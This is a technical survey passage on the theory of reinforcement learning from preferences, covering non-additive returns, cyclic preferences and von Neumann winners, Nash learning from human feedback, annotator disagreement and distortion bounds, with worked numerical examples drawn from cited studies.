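Both candidates predict 0.39 for Y, so while the learner plays only Y, the data can't distinguish them. Suppose the learner fits the rival rewards. Y is the best action under those rewards, so the learner plays Y again, and the new data fit the rival perfectly. The exploration algorithm is optimistic about future values, but it uses the fitted rewards as if they were exact, and in this example its optimism never leads it to X. The learner therefore loses 0.01 in every episode.

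The learner can fix this by being optimistic about the reward and the values together. The true rewards fit the data as well as the rival does and give X a total of 0.40, so the learner tries X once the data have ruled out values that are too high. It observes a total of 0.40 where the rival predicts 0.38, so the data now favor the true rewards.

The example is a worst case because the tie must break the wrong way every time, and even then the learner loses only 2.5% of the best return. A learner with a KL penalty would also avoid the failure, because its policy keeps some probability on X. The failure is more relevant to systems that explore deterministically than to the standard RLHF pipeline, in which the policy samples its replies.

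### Deterministic dynamics

In text generation the next state follows with certainty from the current state and the action. The value of an action is then exactly its reward plus the value of the next state, so a reward is a difference between two values. Any candidate value function f, with f(s) as the value of the best action in s, therefore implies a total for every trajectory:

R_f(τ) = Σ_h [ f(s_h, a_h) − f(s_{h+1}) ],

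where the value after the last step is zero. DPO makes a similar substitution when it reads a reward off a policy.

Chen, Jia and colleagues use this formula to simplify their algorithm. The learner fits f directly to the observed totals, with a bonus for a high starting value, and plays the best action according to f. The algorithm needs a class that contains the true value function, but no separate reward class or completeness assumption, and it runs one episode per round instead of H. In the example with X and Y, the value functions for both candidates imply a total of 0.39 for Y. The bonus favours the candidate whose value function starts at 0.40, so the learner tries X and rules out the other candidate.

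The bound is of order H⁴/ε² instead of H³/ε², multiplied by a coverability that averages over prompts. The result applies only to numerical totals. Because every prefix of a text is a separate state, it is useful for text only if the candidate policies are few or stay near the base model.

### A judge with a hidden state

A return can also fail to be a sum because the judge's state of mind changes during the episode. A reader annoyed by the second paragraph of a long answer, for example, may judge the rest more harshly. Kausik and colleagues model this as reinforcement learning with partially observed reward states (PORRL). At each step the judge has an internal state, such as a mood or confidence that the text is making progress, which depends on everything that has happened in the episode, including earlier internal states. The reward depends on the visible state, the action and this internal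 state, which the learner never sees.

The learner doesn't have to infer the judge's mood, because it can replace the reward for each visible history with its average over the moods that history might have produced. This leaves every policy's expected return unchanged. The averaged reward depends on the visible history, so a judge with moods is equivalent to a non-Markovian return. The equivalence holds because the mood follows the same rule in every episode, so the model doesn't cover a judge whose standards drift from one episode to the next.

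One could treat the whole history as the state and run a standard algorithm, but that wastes data. The reward depends on the history, while the dynamics still depend only on the current state and action. The algorithm POR-UCRL estimates the two separately. For numerical or yes-or-no feedback,

regret ≤ Õ( [ mS√(HA) + Σ_h √(D_h log N_h) ] √T ),

where m is the number of steps at which the judge responds, the sum runs over those steps, and D_h and N_h are the eluder dimension and the size of the reward class at step h. If the judge responds only at the end, m is 1, and with 10 states, 2 actions and 5 steps the first term in the brackets is 32. With histories in place of states it would be about 5 million.

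When the feedback is a comparison, a learner that treats the pair of policies as one large policy and trains it on the judge's answers will learn to play the best policy against a terrible one, because that wins the most comparisons. With the replies A, B and C from before, it would play A against C in every episode, win 88% of the time and have a score regret of 1 per episode. Kausik and colleagues prove that this approach gives linear regret for every algorithm that is good at maximising the feedback. They instead generalise the rule of Pacchiano and colleagues, which plays only policies that may still be optimal. Moving from single trajectories to differences between them raises the eluder dimension at most ninefold, up to a change in its threshold, so the regret bound keeps its order.

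### When every step has to succeed

For some returns, no algorithm can learn efficiently in the worst case. For example, a proof is correct only if every line is, so its return is the product of the scores of its lines. *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?* proves that a learner with a fixed dataset may need on the order of 2^H trajectories for such a return, even if the dynamics are deterministic and the data cover each individual step well.

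Suppose each of H steps has two actions, one of them right, and the data come from random choices. The right action appears half the time at every step, which is excellent coverage by the usual definition. But only one trajectory in 2^H gets every action right, and all the others score 0. With 20 steps, that is about one in a million. The same work also gives conditions under which learning from a return that isn't a sum takes only polynomially many trajectories. Roughly, different per-step rewards must lead to noticeably different returns, and the difference must persist as the learner works backwards one step at a time.

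Collecting new data doesn't remove the problem. Kausik and colleagues consider a combination lock with H digits, each with A options. If the learner finds out only at the end whether the lock opens, every algorithm has regret of at least order √(A^H T). With 6 digits and 10 options, A^H is a million.

If the lock instead clicks, perhaps faintly, whenever all the digits so far are right, the learner can find the digits one at a time, testing about 10 options for each. POR-UCRL doesn't benefit from this in theory, because it learns the reward at each step separately and its bound still contains dimensions as large as A^H. An algorithm that learns value functions does benefit, because each value is tied to the next. Kausik and colleagues define a dimension that measures how hard each step is once the learner has mastered the earlier ones. For the lock with clicks, this dimension is A, and the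 regret bound is polynomial in A and H. They recommend using one network for the values at all steps, rather than one per step, so that what the learner finds out about one digit carries over to the next.

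## What can be guaranteed when no reward explains the preferences?

Almost every result so far assumes that a hidden return determines the judge's answers. Suppose instead that a judge compares three replies to one prompt and prefers A to B 60% of the time, B to C 90% of the time, and C to A 70% of the time. A reward r that matched these majorities would need r(A) > r(B) > r(C) > r(A), which is impossible. Changing the link function doesn't help, because under every increasing link, the reply with the higher reward wins more than half the time.

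An engineer can still fit a Bradley-Terry reward to such data. With equal numbers of comparisons for each pair, the fitted reward ranks B first and predicts that A beats B 37% of the time, when the actual rate is 60%. With a hundred times as many comparisons of A with B as of each other pair, it ranks A first. The learner's choice therefore depends on how many comparisons of each pair the engineer collected, and another reply usually beats whichever one it picks.

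*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (2025) proves that, if there are no ties, a reward can score the preferred option higher in every pair exactly when the preferences contain no cycles. Even without cycles, a Bradley-Terry reward may not match the win percentages. If A beats B 90% of the time and B beats C 90% of the time, the Bradley-Terry model requires A to beat C 98.8% of the time, so no Bradley-Terry reward fits if A beats C only 60% of the time.

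### Evidence from lotteries

In 1969 the psychologist Amos Tversky predicted when people would choose in cycles. He used five lotteries, each with a slightly lower chance of winning and a slightly larger prize than the one before. Someone who ignores small differences in probability picks the lottery with the larger prize in each neighbouring pair. But the difference in probability between the first and last lotteries is too big to ignore, so the same person picks the safer one, which completes a cycle.

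According to *Violations of transitive preference* (Ranyard, Montgomery and colleagues, 2024), Tversky pretested 18 students for this study, kept the eight whose answers fitted his prediction, and had each choose 20 times from every pair over five weekly sessions. He concluded that five of the eight had cyclic preferences. In 1985 Iverson and Falmagne found an error in his statistical test, and their corrected test supported that conclusion for only one student. More accurate methods later put the number at three.

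Someone's choice frequencies can form a cycle even if their preferences never do. Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, in *Transitivity of Preferences*, give the example of an adviser who always meets her student at the nearest of three places. She teaches in a different building on each of three days, so her ranking is ABC on Monday, BCA on Wednesday and CAB on Friday. Over the week, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A two-thirds of the time each.

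Shifting rankings can't produce every cycle, however. Any ranking that puts A above B and B above C also puts A above C, so

P(A ≻ B) + P(B ≻ C) − P(A ≻ C) ≤ 1.

The adviser's choices reach this limit exactly. The three replies above exceed it, with 0.6 + 0.9 − 0.3 = 1.2, so no mixture of consistent rankings could produce them. Regenwetter and colleagues tested the limit on many earlier datasets and found violations about as rarely as chance would produce them. But according to Ranyard and colleagues, later Bayesian analyses of four replications of Tversky's study found strong evidence against the limit for about a quarter of participants.

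Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Garagnani (2024), in *Identifying Nontransitive Preferences*, used response times to separate noise from real cycles. People decide slowly and make the most errors when two options are nearly equal, so noise is unlikely to cause a cycle made up entirely of fast choices. In a rough count on two lottery datasets, 54% and 90% of the cycles contained only fast choices. This count can't rule out shifting rankings, since the adviser might choose quickly every day. Their formal method also uses choice frequencies, and they argue that it rules out shifting rankings too. Some people probably do have cyclic preferences, but the lotteries in this research were designed to provoke them, so the results are weak evidence about preferences between ordinary replies to prompts.

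### Cycles in data about language models

There is little direct evidence about people's judgments of text. *Cost-Aware Best-LLM Identification using Dueling Feedback* (2026) examined votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare replies from different language models. One model beat each of the others head to head, but the win percentages violated stronger assumptions about ordering. These percentages are averages over many prompts, so they could hide cycles on individual prompts.

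There is more evidence about AI judges, which now supply many of the labels. *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) used two older OpenAI models to compare replies from sets of three language models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences formed a cycle on 4% to 8% of instructions, most often when the three models were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's did so on 21% to 23%, close to the 25% that coin flips would produce. Averaging GPT-4-Turbo's judgments over all instructions left no cycles among 20 models. *LFQA-HP-1M* (Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury, 2026) tested judges on long answers and found cycle rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

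Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, tested whether noise could explain such inconsistencies. They gave seven open-weight models every pair from sets of 50 items, in both orders and with four wordings. When asked whom a runaway car should hit, for example, GPT-OSS 20B chose a male athlete over a male executive, the executive over an old woman, and the old woman over the athlete. In nearly all combinations of model and task, the choices were too inconsistent to come from one ordering plus random noise.

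Their explanation is that the model switches between several consistent orderings, much like the adviser's schedule. A mixture of orderings often predicted held-out choices better than a single ordering did. But in 8 of the 28 combinations, the fitted mixture reduced to one ordering, so mixing doesn't seem to explain every inconsistency.

*Beyond Bradley-Terry Models* (2024) and *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (2026) build cycles on purpose. Both start from replies with separate ratings for qualities such as honesty and helpfulness, and judge each pair on a different quality. These datasets test whether a model can represent a cycle, but they don't show how common cycles are. Engineers may instead treat cycles as errors. The *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) pipeline, for example, keeps a Bradley-Terry reward and corrects or down-weights labels that form cycles.

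### A policy that nothing beats

When preferences contain a cycle, there may be no single reply that beats or ties all the others, but a randomised policy, called a von Neumann winner, can still do so. A policy π* is a von Neumann winner if P(π* ≻ π) ≥ 1/2 for every policy π, where P(π ≻ π′) is the probability that a reply drawn from π beats one drawn from π′.

For a cycle of three replies, the winner plays each reply in proportion to the margin between the other two. In the example, the margins above one half are 0.4 for B over C, 0.2 for C over A, and 0.1 for A over B. The winner therefore plays A, B and C with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. Its chances of winning are

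- against A: (4 × 0.5 + 2 × 0.4 + 1 × 0.7)/7 = 0.5,
- against B: (4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.1)/7 = 0.5,
- against C: (4 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.5)/7 = 0.5.

Any other policy is a mixture of these three replies, so it also beats the winner exactly half the time. The winner's proportions matter, because a policy that played each reply a third of the time would lose to B 60% of the time.

A von Neumann winner always exists when there are finitely many replies. Let v be the highest win rate any policy can guarantee against all opponents. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, there is an opponent that no policy beats more than a fraction v of the time. That opponent therefore wins at least 1 − v of the time against every policy. Since no policy can guarantee more than v, 1 − v is at most v, so v is at least one half. The argument needs randomised policies because the theorem fails if each player must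 commit to one reply.

Wang and colleagues use this fact to reinterpret PbOP, the algorithm of Chen, Zhong and colleagues. PbOP's √T bound requires a policy that beats or ties every other. Such a policy always exists if policies can be randomised, so the bound already covers cyclic preferences.

### Learning the winner by playing a game

Wang and colleagues turn the search for the winner into a two-player game. Each player controls one of two copies of the environment and can't see the other copy. At the end, the judge compares the two trajectories, and the first player's payoff is the probability that its trajectory wins. At an equilibrium, neither player can gain by switching policies, and each player's policy is a von Neumann winner.

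The game becomes tractable if the judge looks only at the final states. Each player then faces an environment with fixed dynamics and a final-state reward, which the opponent changes from episode to episode. The learner runs two copies of an existing algorithm for this adversarial problem, and after each episode it gives the judge's bit y to one copy as a reward and 1 − y to the other. If both copies have low regret, no fixed policy would have done much better against the policies that either one played. A policy drawn at random from those the learner played is therefore hard to beat.

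With S states, A actions and H steps, this takes on the order of S²AH³/ε² episodes, each with one comparison, to come within ε of the winner. For 10 states, 2 actions, 5 steps and ε = 0.1, that is 2.5 million episodes, ignoring constants. A version for linear dynamics with d features also runs efficiently, but its bound is of order d⁷H¹⁴/ε⁷ episodes, so halving ε multiplies the bound by 128.

Text meets the condition on final states because the last state is the whole reply, but it has far too many states for the first bound to be useful. For judgments that depend on the whole trajectory, Wang and colleagues prove a bound of order 1/ε² with general function classes, but they don't show that the learner can compute its policies efficiently.

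### Adding the penalty

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023), by Rémi Munos and colleagues, brought the game to language models and added the KL penalty. The first player maximises, and the second minimises,

P(π₁ ≻ π₂) − (1/η) KL(π₁ ‖ π₀) + (1/η) KL(π₂ ‖ π₀).

Each player pays for moving away from the base model π₀, and this makes the equilibrium π* unique. It satisfies

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) exp(η P(y ≻ π*)),

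which is the formula behind DPO with the reward replaced by the reply's chance of beating the equilibrium policy itself. Since π* appears on both sides, the learner has to find it by iteration.

Repeatedly switching to the best response to the last policy can produce a cycle. In the example with a weak penalty, the best response to A is C, to C is B, and to B is A again. The Nash-MD algorithm in *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* avoids this by playing against a mixture of the current policy and the initial one, and its final policy converges to the equilibrium. *Proximal Point Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) proves that a simple gradient method for self-play converges for policies with adjustable parameters, but it also identifies a possible instability and adds a stabilising step to each update.

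Gokul Swamy and colleagues studied self-play without a penalty in 2024. Because the game is symmetric, one learner can play both sides. In round t, its reward for a reply y is P(y ≻ π_t), the probability that y beats its current policy π_t. Its average reward is one half, since a policy beats itself half the time. If its total regret over T rounds is at most R, no fixed policy could have averaged more than 1/2 + R/T, so no policy beats the average of π₁, …, π_T with a probability above 1/2 + R/T. Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024) write in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model* that Swamy's analysis assumes the learner observes the probability of winning, rather than the single bit that a real comparison gives.

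### Guarantees from a limited number of comparisons

As Kaufmann and colleagues point out, Munos and colleagues assume the judge's preference probabilities are known, so the Munos result concerns computation, not data. Ye and colleagues ask how many comparisons a learner needs when it must estimate these probabilities. They assume that the true preference function is one of N candidates and that the learner can compute the equilibrium for any candidate.

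Their offline algorithm is pessimistic. It keeps every candidate that fits the data nearly as well as the best one, and chooses the policy with the highest value against the worst combination of opponent and plausible candidate. With probability at least 1 − δ, its shortfall in the penalised game is at most

4 √( 2C log(N/δ)/n ),

where C is a coverage coefficient. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and C = 1, a shortfall of 0.1 takes about 54,000 comparisons.

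Good coverage is much harder to achieve without a reward. Comparisons of A with B and of B with C determine how A fares against C only if a reward exists, as the cycle shows, so the coverage coefficient measures how well the data cover the equilibrium policy against every possible opponent. For 1,000 replies with nothing in common, 999 well-chosen pairs can link all the rewards, but there are 499,500 pairs to check for cycles. Ye and colleagues expect the coefficient to be enormous for language models. They cite a training run in which the tuned model gave replies on average more than e²⁵ (about 70 billion) times their original probability.

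They therefore also give an online algorithm with two policies. The main policy plays the equilibrium for the current estimate. The second, which they call the enhancer, looks for the opponent whose results against the main policy are most uncertain. The judge compares a large batch of their replies, and the learner refits. Up to logarithms, the total number of comparisons is of order d² log N/ε², where d is a relative of the eluder dimension. (The logarithmic regret bound for greedy sampling also covers this setting.)

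Ye and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model with a larger network as the judge. On the AlpacaEval 2 test, the online method won 17.7% of comparisons with GPT-4. Of the offline methods, DPO, which assumes a reward, won 9.3%, and IPO, which doesn't, won 9.4%. The gain seems to come from new comparisons rather than from dropping the reward.

### Following the preferences from reply to reply

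*A Markov Chain Approach to Preference Alignment* (Koriyama and Liang, 2026) derives a policy from cyclic preferences without using a game. The procedure starts with a reply x from the base model and replaces it with a reply y drawn with probability proportional to π₀(y) exp(U(x, y)), where U(x, y) is larger the more the judge prefers y to x. It then repeats the step from y. The share of time spent on each reply converges, and the limit is that reply's probability under the new policy.

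Convergence is fast when U is close to a difference of two rewards. Let u be the largest error of the best approximation to U by a function of x plus a function of y. Each step multiplies the distance from the final policy by at most the smaller of u and 1 − e^(−2u). If u is zero, one step reaches the usual optimum of reward minus penalty.

The table shows the results of three methods on the example, with U(x, y) = η(P(y ≻ x) − 1/2) and a base model that gives each reply equal probability. The first method uses a reply's average win rate against the base model as its reward. Each cell gives the rounded percentages for A, B and C.

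| η | Average win rate as reward | Nash learning | Markov chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 32, 37, 31 | 33, 37, 31 | 33, 37, 31 |
| 10 | 18, 69, 13 | 42, 43, 15 | 32, 39, 28 |
| 100 | 0, 100, 0 | 56, 31, 13 | 33, 33, 33 |

At η = 1 the methods nearly agree, as Koriyama and Liang prove they must when the cyclic part of U is small. At η = 100, Nash learning approaches the von Neumann winner, while the first method always gives B, which loses to A. The Markov chain almost always moves from A to C to B and back to A, so it spends equal time on each regardless of the margins. It is therefore a reasonable alternative when cycles are mild and penalties are strong, but it does not compute the von Neumann winner.

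Koriyama and Liang object that Nash learning is too pessimistic because it optimizes against the worst possible opponent, and a chat user isn't an opponent. They add that their procedure can refine a reply the user already has. In a symmetric cycle of three replies, a user who wants one particular reply needs to see three replies on average if each is drawn independently from the Nash policy, but two if each new reply is the one that beats the last.

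### How often, but not by how much

The von Neumann winner is chosen for how often it wins, regardless of the size of its wins and losses. In the earlier example from Zhang and Ying, the policy with the higher average return wins only 36% of comparisons, so the other policy is the von Neumann winner. Wang and colleagues note that when a reward explains the preferences and the dynamics are deterministic, the von Neumann winner is the policy with the highest reward. The two can therefore differ only when the environment involves chance or no reward explains the preferences.

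A defender can reply that comparisons show how much better one option is than another only if we assume a link function. If that difference matters, as it does when a rare outcome is very harmful, the remedy is to collect ratings or other feedback that measures it.

The winner also depends on which policies are available. Without C, the winner always plays A, which beats B. Adding C moves two-sevenths of the probability to B, although the judge's opinion of A and B hasn't changed. Every rule that follows the majority between two options shares this apparent defect. In a cycle, some other reply beats whichever one the rule favours, so removing the third reply forces the rule to switch.

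The von Neumann winner does resist manipulation through near-duplicate replies. Suppose the base model writes A in three wordings that the judge treats alike. The von Neumann winner still gives them a combined probability of 4/7. A rule that picks the reply with the highest average win rate switches from B to C, because C beats A and now faces more copies of it. Wang and colleagues cite a theorem from social choice theory that only the von Neumann winner has both this kind of stability and the property that pooling two sets of judgments with the same winner doesn't change the winner.

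## What happens when judges disagree, err or change with context?

The von Neumann winner can be defined without a reward, but the definition assumes that the judge's win probabilities are fixed and correct. In practice, labels come from many people, who make mistakes, want different things and may change their answers over time. Their deviations are errors if they are all trying to report one true objective, and theory can then bound how much those errors harm learning. But if they want different things, somebody first has to decide whose preferences the learner should satisfy.

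### Errors around one true objective

In *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, Shi, Liang and colleagues (2026) assume a true objective. In each episode the learner runs its own policy and a fixed reference policy, and M sources, such as annotators or reward models, each give a preference between the two trajectories. An ideal judge would prefer the learner's trajectory with some probability p*. A source's probability may differ from p*, but the absolute differences add up to at most ω over T episodes. Regret is the total shortfall in the ideal judge's probability of preferring the learner's policy to the reference.

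If the learner knows the dynamics and the return is linear in d features, then

regret ≤ Õ( d√(T/M) + dω ).

The √(T/M) term comes from random noise, which averaging M independent labels reduces. The ω term comes from systematic error, which adding more sources doesn't reduce. With T = 10,000, M = 4 and ω = 50, and ignoring d and constants, both terms are 50. Increasing M to 100 lowers the noise term to 10 but leaves the ω term at 50.

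No algorithm can improve on a regret of the larger of √(T/M) and ω by more than constant and logarithmic factors. The ω term is unavoidable because sources that deviate from the ideal judge can hide which action is better. For example, the ideal judge might prefer one action to the reference with probability 0.505 and another with probability 0.5. If every source tosses a fair coin instead, its total deviation over 10,000 rounds is at most 0.005 × 10,000 = 50. The labels then give the learner no information about which action is better, so on average it picks the worse one half the time and has a regret of 25.

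A learner that pools all the labels and treats them as unbiased can do much worse. Its regret can reach order ω√T, which is 5,000 in the example, or half the maximum possible. Its confidence set allows only for random noise, so a few biased labels about an unfamiliar kind of trajectory can push the truth outside the set. The learner then keeps playing policies that look good only because of the bias. (The proof of this step relies on earlier work on corrupted bandits and doesn't construct such a case itself.) The algorithm of Shi and colleagues gives less weight to comparisons whose outcome was very uncertain when the learner made them, so no single label can move the estimate far.

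If the learner doesn't know the dynamics, the bound gains a term of order √(H²d³T), where d is now the number of features of the dynamics. Adding sources doesn't reduce this term, because they all judge the same trajectory. Over 10,000 episodes with 5 steps and 10 features, the term is about 16,000, which is more than the largest possible regret. The learner also has to set an upper limit on ω in advance, and the guarantee doesn't hold if the true value is higher.

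The condition on ω excludes most lasting disagreement. A budget of 50 over 10,000 episodes allows an average deviation of half a percentage point. An annotator whose taste for long replies shifts their probabilities by 5 percentage points in every comparison exceeds that budget after 1,000 episodes. For such an annotator, ω grows in proportion to T, and so does the regret bound. The budget must also hold whatever the learner plays, so a source with fixed standards can deviate by at most ω/T on any comparison that the learner can repeat. The theorem therefore suits occasional mistakes, or a bias that somebody notices and corrects, but not annotators whose preferences permanently differ. Shi and colleagues leave that case to future work.

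### A weak majority and a strong minority

Suppose that 60% of people prefer reply A to reply B by 3 units of utility, and the other 40% prefer B by 10. Each person follows the Bradley-Terry model exactly, so none of the cycles or unknown links of earlier sections are involved. If the judge is a person picked at random, A wins with probability

0.6 · σ(3) + 0.4 · σ(−10) = 0.57.

A reward model fitted to the pooled labels scores A 0.29 higher than B, but B's average utility is higher by 0.4 · 10 − 0.6 · 3 = 2.2.

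The labels barely reflect how strongly the minority prefers B. If the minority preferred B by 4 instead of 10, A would win 57.9% of comparisons instead of 57.2%, but average utility would now favour A by 0.2. An engineer with one anonymous answer per person can't tell these two populations apart, because a slightly larger majority would raise A's win rate by the same amount.

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes variation in judges' labels as a problem of hidden context, meaning anything that affects a label but is missing from the reward model's input, such as the annotator's identity, the day of the week or the task instructions. In the paper's example, a chatbot advises high school students on college admissions. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for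 low-income students. Training on the pooled labels therefore makes the chatbot mention the grant less often, even though the information helps low-income students far more than it bothers the others.

### Ranking by Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues also show that with unlimited comparisons, spread evenly over all pairs, a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to the pooled data ranks replies by Borda count. This voting rule scores each option by its average chance of beating the others.

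Borda count can go wrong even when the majority is right about every pair. Take three replies and three groups of people who answer without error:

| Share of people | Utility of A | Utility of B | Utility of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 10% | 10 | 0 | 1 |
| 40% | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The average utilities are 6 for A, 1.3 for B and 0.5 for C, and the majority agrees with this order in every comparison. A beats each of the others 60% of the time, so its average win rate is 60%. B beats A only 40% of the time but beats C 90% of the time, so its average win rate is 65%, and the fitted reward ranks B first.

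Annotators can exploit this. If everyone in the largest group falsely claimed to prefer C to B, B's average would fall to 0.40 and A, their favourite, would rank first. Borda count has long been known to reward this kind of misreporting in elections. Annotators would have reason to try it only if they knew roughly how others answer and had a stake in the result.

Some disagreement is harmless. If hidden context adds random variation that is independent and identically distributed across replies, the fitted reward orders replies by average utility under a mild condition. The Pell Grant example violates this assumption because opinions vary much more about one topic than about others. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no deterministic method can always recover the order of average utilities from comparisons, even with unlimited data. They don't claim that average utility is always the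 right target, and they warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences could be dangerous.

One proposed method gives each reply a distribution of scores instead of a single number. It was tested on a public dataset from Anthropic in which annotators judged some pairs of replies for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. The reward model's input does not include which criterion applied. The test measured how often each reward model scored a harmful reply above a safe one on prompts designed to trick a chatbot into a harmful answer.

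| Reward model | Training labels | Prefers the harmful reply | Accuracy on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Helpfulness | 52.4% | 72.6% |
| Standard | Harmlessness | 3.7% | 49.5% |
| Standard | Both | 25.1% | 68.2% |
| Distribution, ordinary score | Both | 32.1% | 66.2% |
| Distribution, 1st percentile | Both | 13.4% | 66.2% |

Scoring a reply by the bottom of its distribution penalises replies on which the two criteria conflict. This roughly halved the failure rate compared with the standard model but lowered accuracy by two points. The hidden criterion could also be detected from the distributions, because the text explained only 41% of the variation in scores for the combined labels, compared with 63% and 53% for the separate ones. These tests were of reward models, not of chatbots trained on them. The impossibility result also still applies, because the method flags replies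 on which people disagree, but the comparisons don't determine how strongly each side feels.

### How much average utility can be lost

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) quantified the problem in *Distortion of AI Alignment*. Each person has utilities between 0 and 1 and prefers x to y with probability σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where β is again the multiplier inside the logistic curve. A method's distortion is the highest average utility that any allowed policy could achieve, divided by the average utility of the policy the method learns, for the worst-case population and with unlimited data.

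The example with A and B fits this scale if β is 10 and the two gaps are 0.3 and 1. The average utility is then 0.18 for A and 0.40 for B, so a method that picks A falls short by a factor of 2.2.

Some distortion is unavoidable. If each person answers one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(β/2) · (1 + e^(−β)) / (1 − e^(−β)).

For β = 10 this is 5.0. To get this value, suppose that 4.8% of people give one special reply a utility of 1 and all other replies 0, while everyone else gives the special reply 0 and each of the others 0.01. Because the logistic curve flattens, the minority's strong preference and the majority's weak one cancel exactly, and every pair of replies splits the judges 50 to 50. The special reply has an average utility of 0.048, about five times the others' 0.0095, but a learner that sees only these even splits has almost no chance of finding it among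 many replies.

Nash learning, which looks for a policy that no other allowed policy beats, attains this limit. The proof needs only one inequality. For utilities u and v between 0 and 1,

σ(β(u − v)) − 1/2 ≤ β(u/4 − ℓv), where ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β.

Here 1/4 is the slope of the logistic curve at zero and ℓ is its average slope between 0 and β. Averaging over people turns u and v into the average utilities of two policies. The Nash policy wins at least half the time against every allowed policy, including the one with the highest average utility, so the left side is at least zero when these two are compared. The Nash policy's average utility is therefore at least 4ℓ times the highest possible, which gives the limit of 1/(4ℓ) above.

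| β | Chance that utility 1 beats utility 0 | Unavoidable distortion, attained by Nash learning | Upper bound for RLHF if it may move freely from the base model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.73 | 1.08 | 1.17 |
| 5 | 0.993 | 2.5 | 6.4 |
| 10 | 0.99995 | 5.0 | 25 |

More reliable judges make the guarantee worse, because a person who almost always picks their favourite reveals little about how much they prefer it. In the example with two replies, Nash learning does no better than RLHF, since it follows the majority, picks A and loses the same factor of 2.2. Its advantage is in the worst case over many replies.

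The gap widens when the policy has to stay near the base model. Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially in β, while that of Nash learning stays at the limit. Their construction uses three replies, A, B and C. With β = 10, suppose that 0.03% of people give B a utility of 1 and A and C 0, and that everyone else gives C a utility of 1, A 0.1 and B 0. Nearly all comparisons of A or B are against C, which almost always wins. B beats C slightly more often than A does (3.5 times in 10,000 against 2.7) thanks to its few supporters, so the fitted reward ranks B above A. If the base model almost never writes C, the learner effectively has to choose between A and B. It chooses B, even though B's average utility is about 0.0003 and A's is 0.1.

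This result requires an extreme mismatch between the replies that people compared and the replies that the base model writes. In the standard pipeline, many of the compared replies come from a model similar to the base model. Gölz and colleagues leave open how large the distortion of RLHF can be when the two sets of replies have the same distribution.

### Different replies for different people

The limits above apply to a policy that treats everyone alike. If account settings reveal which group someone belongs to, the learner can give A to the 60% who prefer it and B to the rest. This raises average utility to 0.58, from 0.40 with the best single reply.

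*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) extends Nash learning to groups of users. The groups can overlap; for example, a user may be both a nurse and a Spanish speaker. The algorithm keeps one distribution over replies per group, combines the distributions of the groups that a user belongs to, and updates them after that user's single comparison. This avoids training a separate policy for every combination of groups, which would split the data among up to 2^K policies for K groups. The optimal distortion limit then holds for every group at once, measured against the best single policy for that group.

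The amount of data needed grows only with the logarithm of K but in inverse proportion to the size of the smallest group. Suppose there are four replies and ten groups, the smallest containing a tenth of all users. After a million adaptively chosen comparisons, the theorem guarantees with 95% probability that no fixed policy beats the learned one more than about 58% of the time within any group. A group's distortion approaches 1 if nearly all its members have the same favourite reply and the policy is free to give it. The old limit remains if group membership does not help predict what people like.

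In a test with human ratings of four coffees, Brodkey and colleagues simulated one comparison per person and measured utility with held-out ratings. The average distortion in the worst-off group was 1.08, compared with 1.28 for ordinary Nash learning. The test is small and its simulated choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, but it shows a gain even with distortion well below the worst-case bound.

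Asking each person more questions can also help, but large gaps take too many comparisons to measure, and one person's repeated answers may not be independent. Researchers therefore pool information across annotators. Liu and colleagues describe models that predict a person's reward from background information, restricted to keep the number of parameters small. They consider the choice of what to estimate the central difficulty. A learner could target average utility, a subgroup's utility, an individual's utility or some robust compromise, and it is often unclear which of these can be identified from sparse, conflicting comparisons.

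### Rewards or decisions

Even a single, consistent judge may not use the criterion that the standard model assumes. In that model, people compare short clips of behaviour by adding up the rewards within each clip. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead judge how far each clip departs from the best possible behaviour.

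They call this departure regret, but unlike a learner's cumulative regret it belongs to one clip and forms part of a model of the judge, so "clip regret" is a safer name. Let V*(s) be the return that the best policy would earn from state s. In a deterministic task,

clip regret = V*(first state) − [rewards in the clip + V*(last state)].

Suppose a van loses 1 point per step and is five steps from its destination. In one clip it drives two steps closer, and in another it drives two steps further away. Both clips have a total reward of −2, so the standard model predicts that a judge will choose each clip half the time. The clip regret is −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 for the first clip and −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 for the second. A logistic curve applied to this difference in regret predicts that the judge will prefer the first clip 98% of the time.

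To test the two models, Knox and colleagues taught people recruited online a delivery game on a 10-by-10 grid. Players earned 50 points for reaching the destination, lost 50 for hitting a sheep, and lost a few with each step, depending on the road. Each participant learned these rewards as dollar amounts and then compared 40 to 50 pairs of clips. After removing people who had misunderstood the task, the researchers had 1,812 preferences from 50 participants.

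| Model of the judge | Average loss on held-out preferences | Typical probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Coin flip | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Clip regret | 0.57 | 57% |

The last column converts the loss into a geometric mean. Clip regret predicts preferences better than summed reward does, but both models leave much of the variation unexplained. A separate test also supports the regret model. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people tended to favour the clip that ended in a better position relative to its start.

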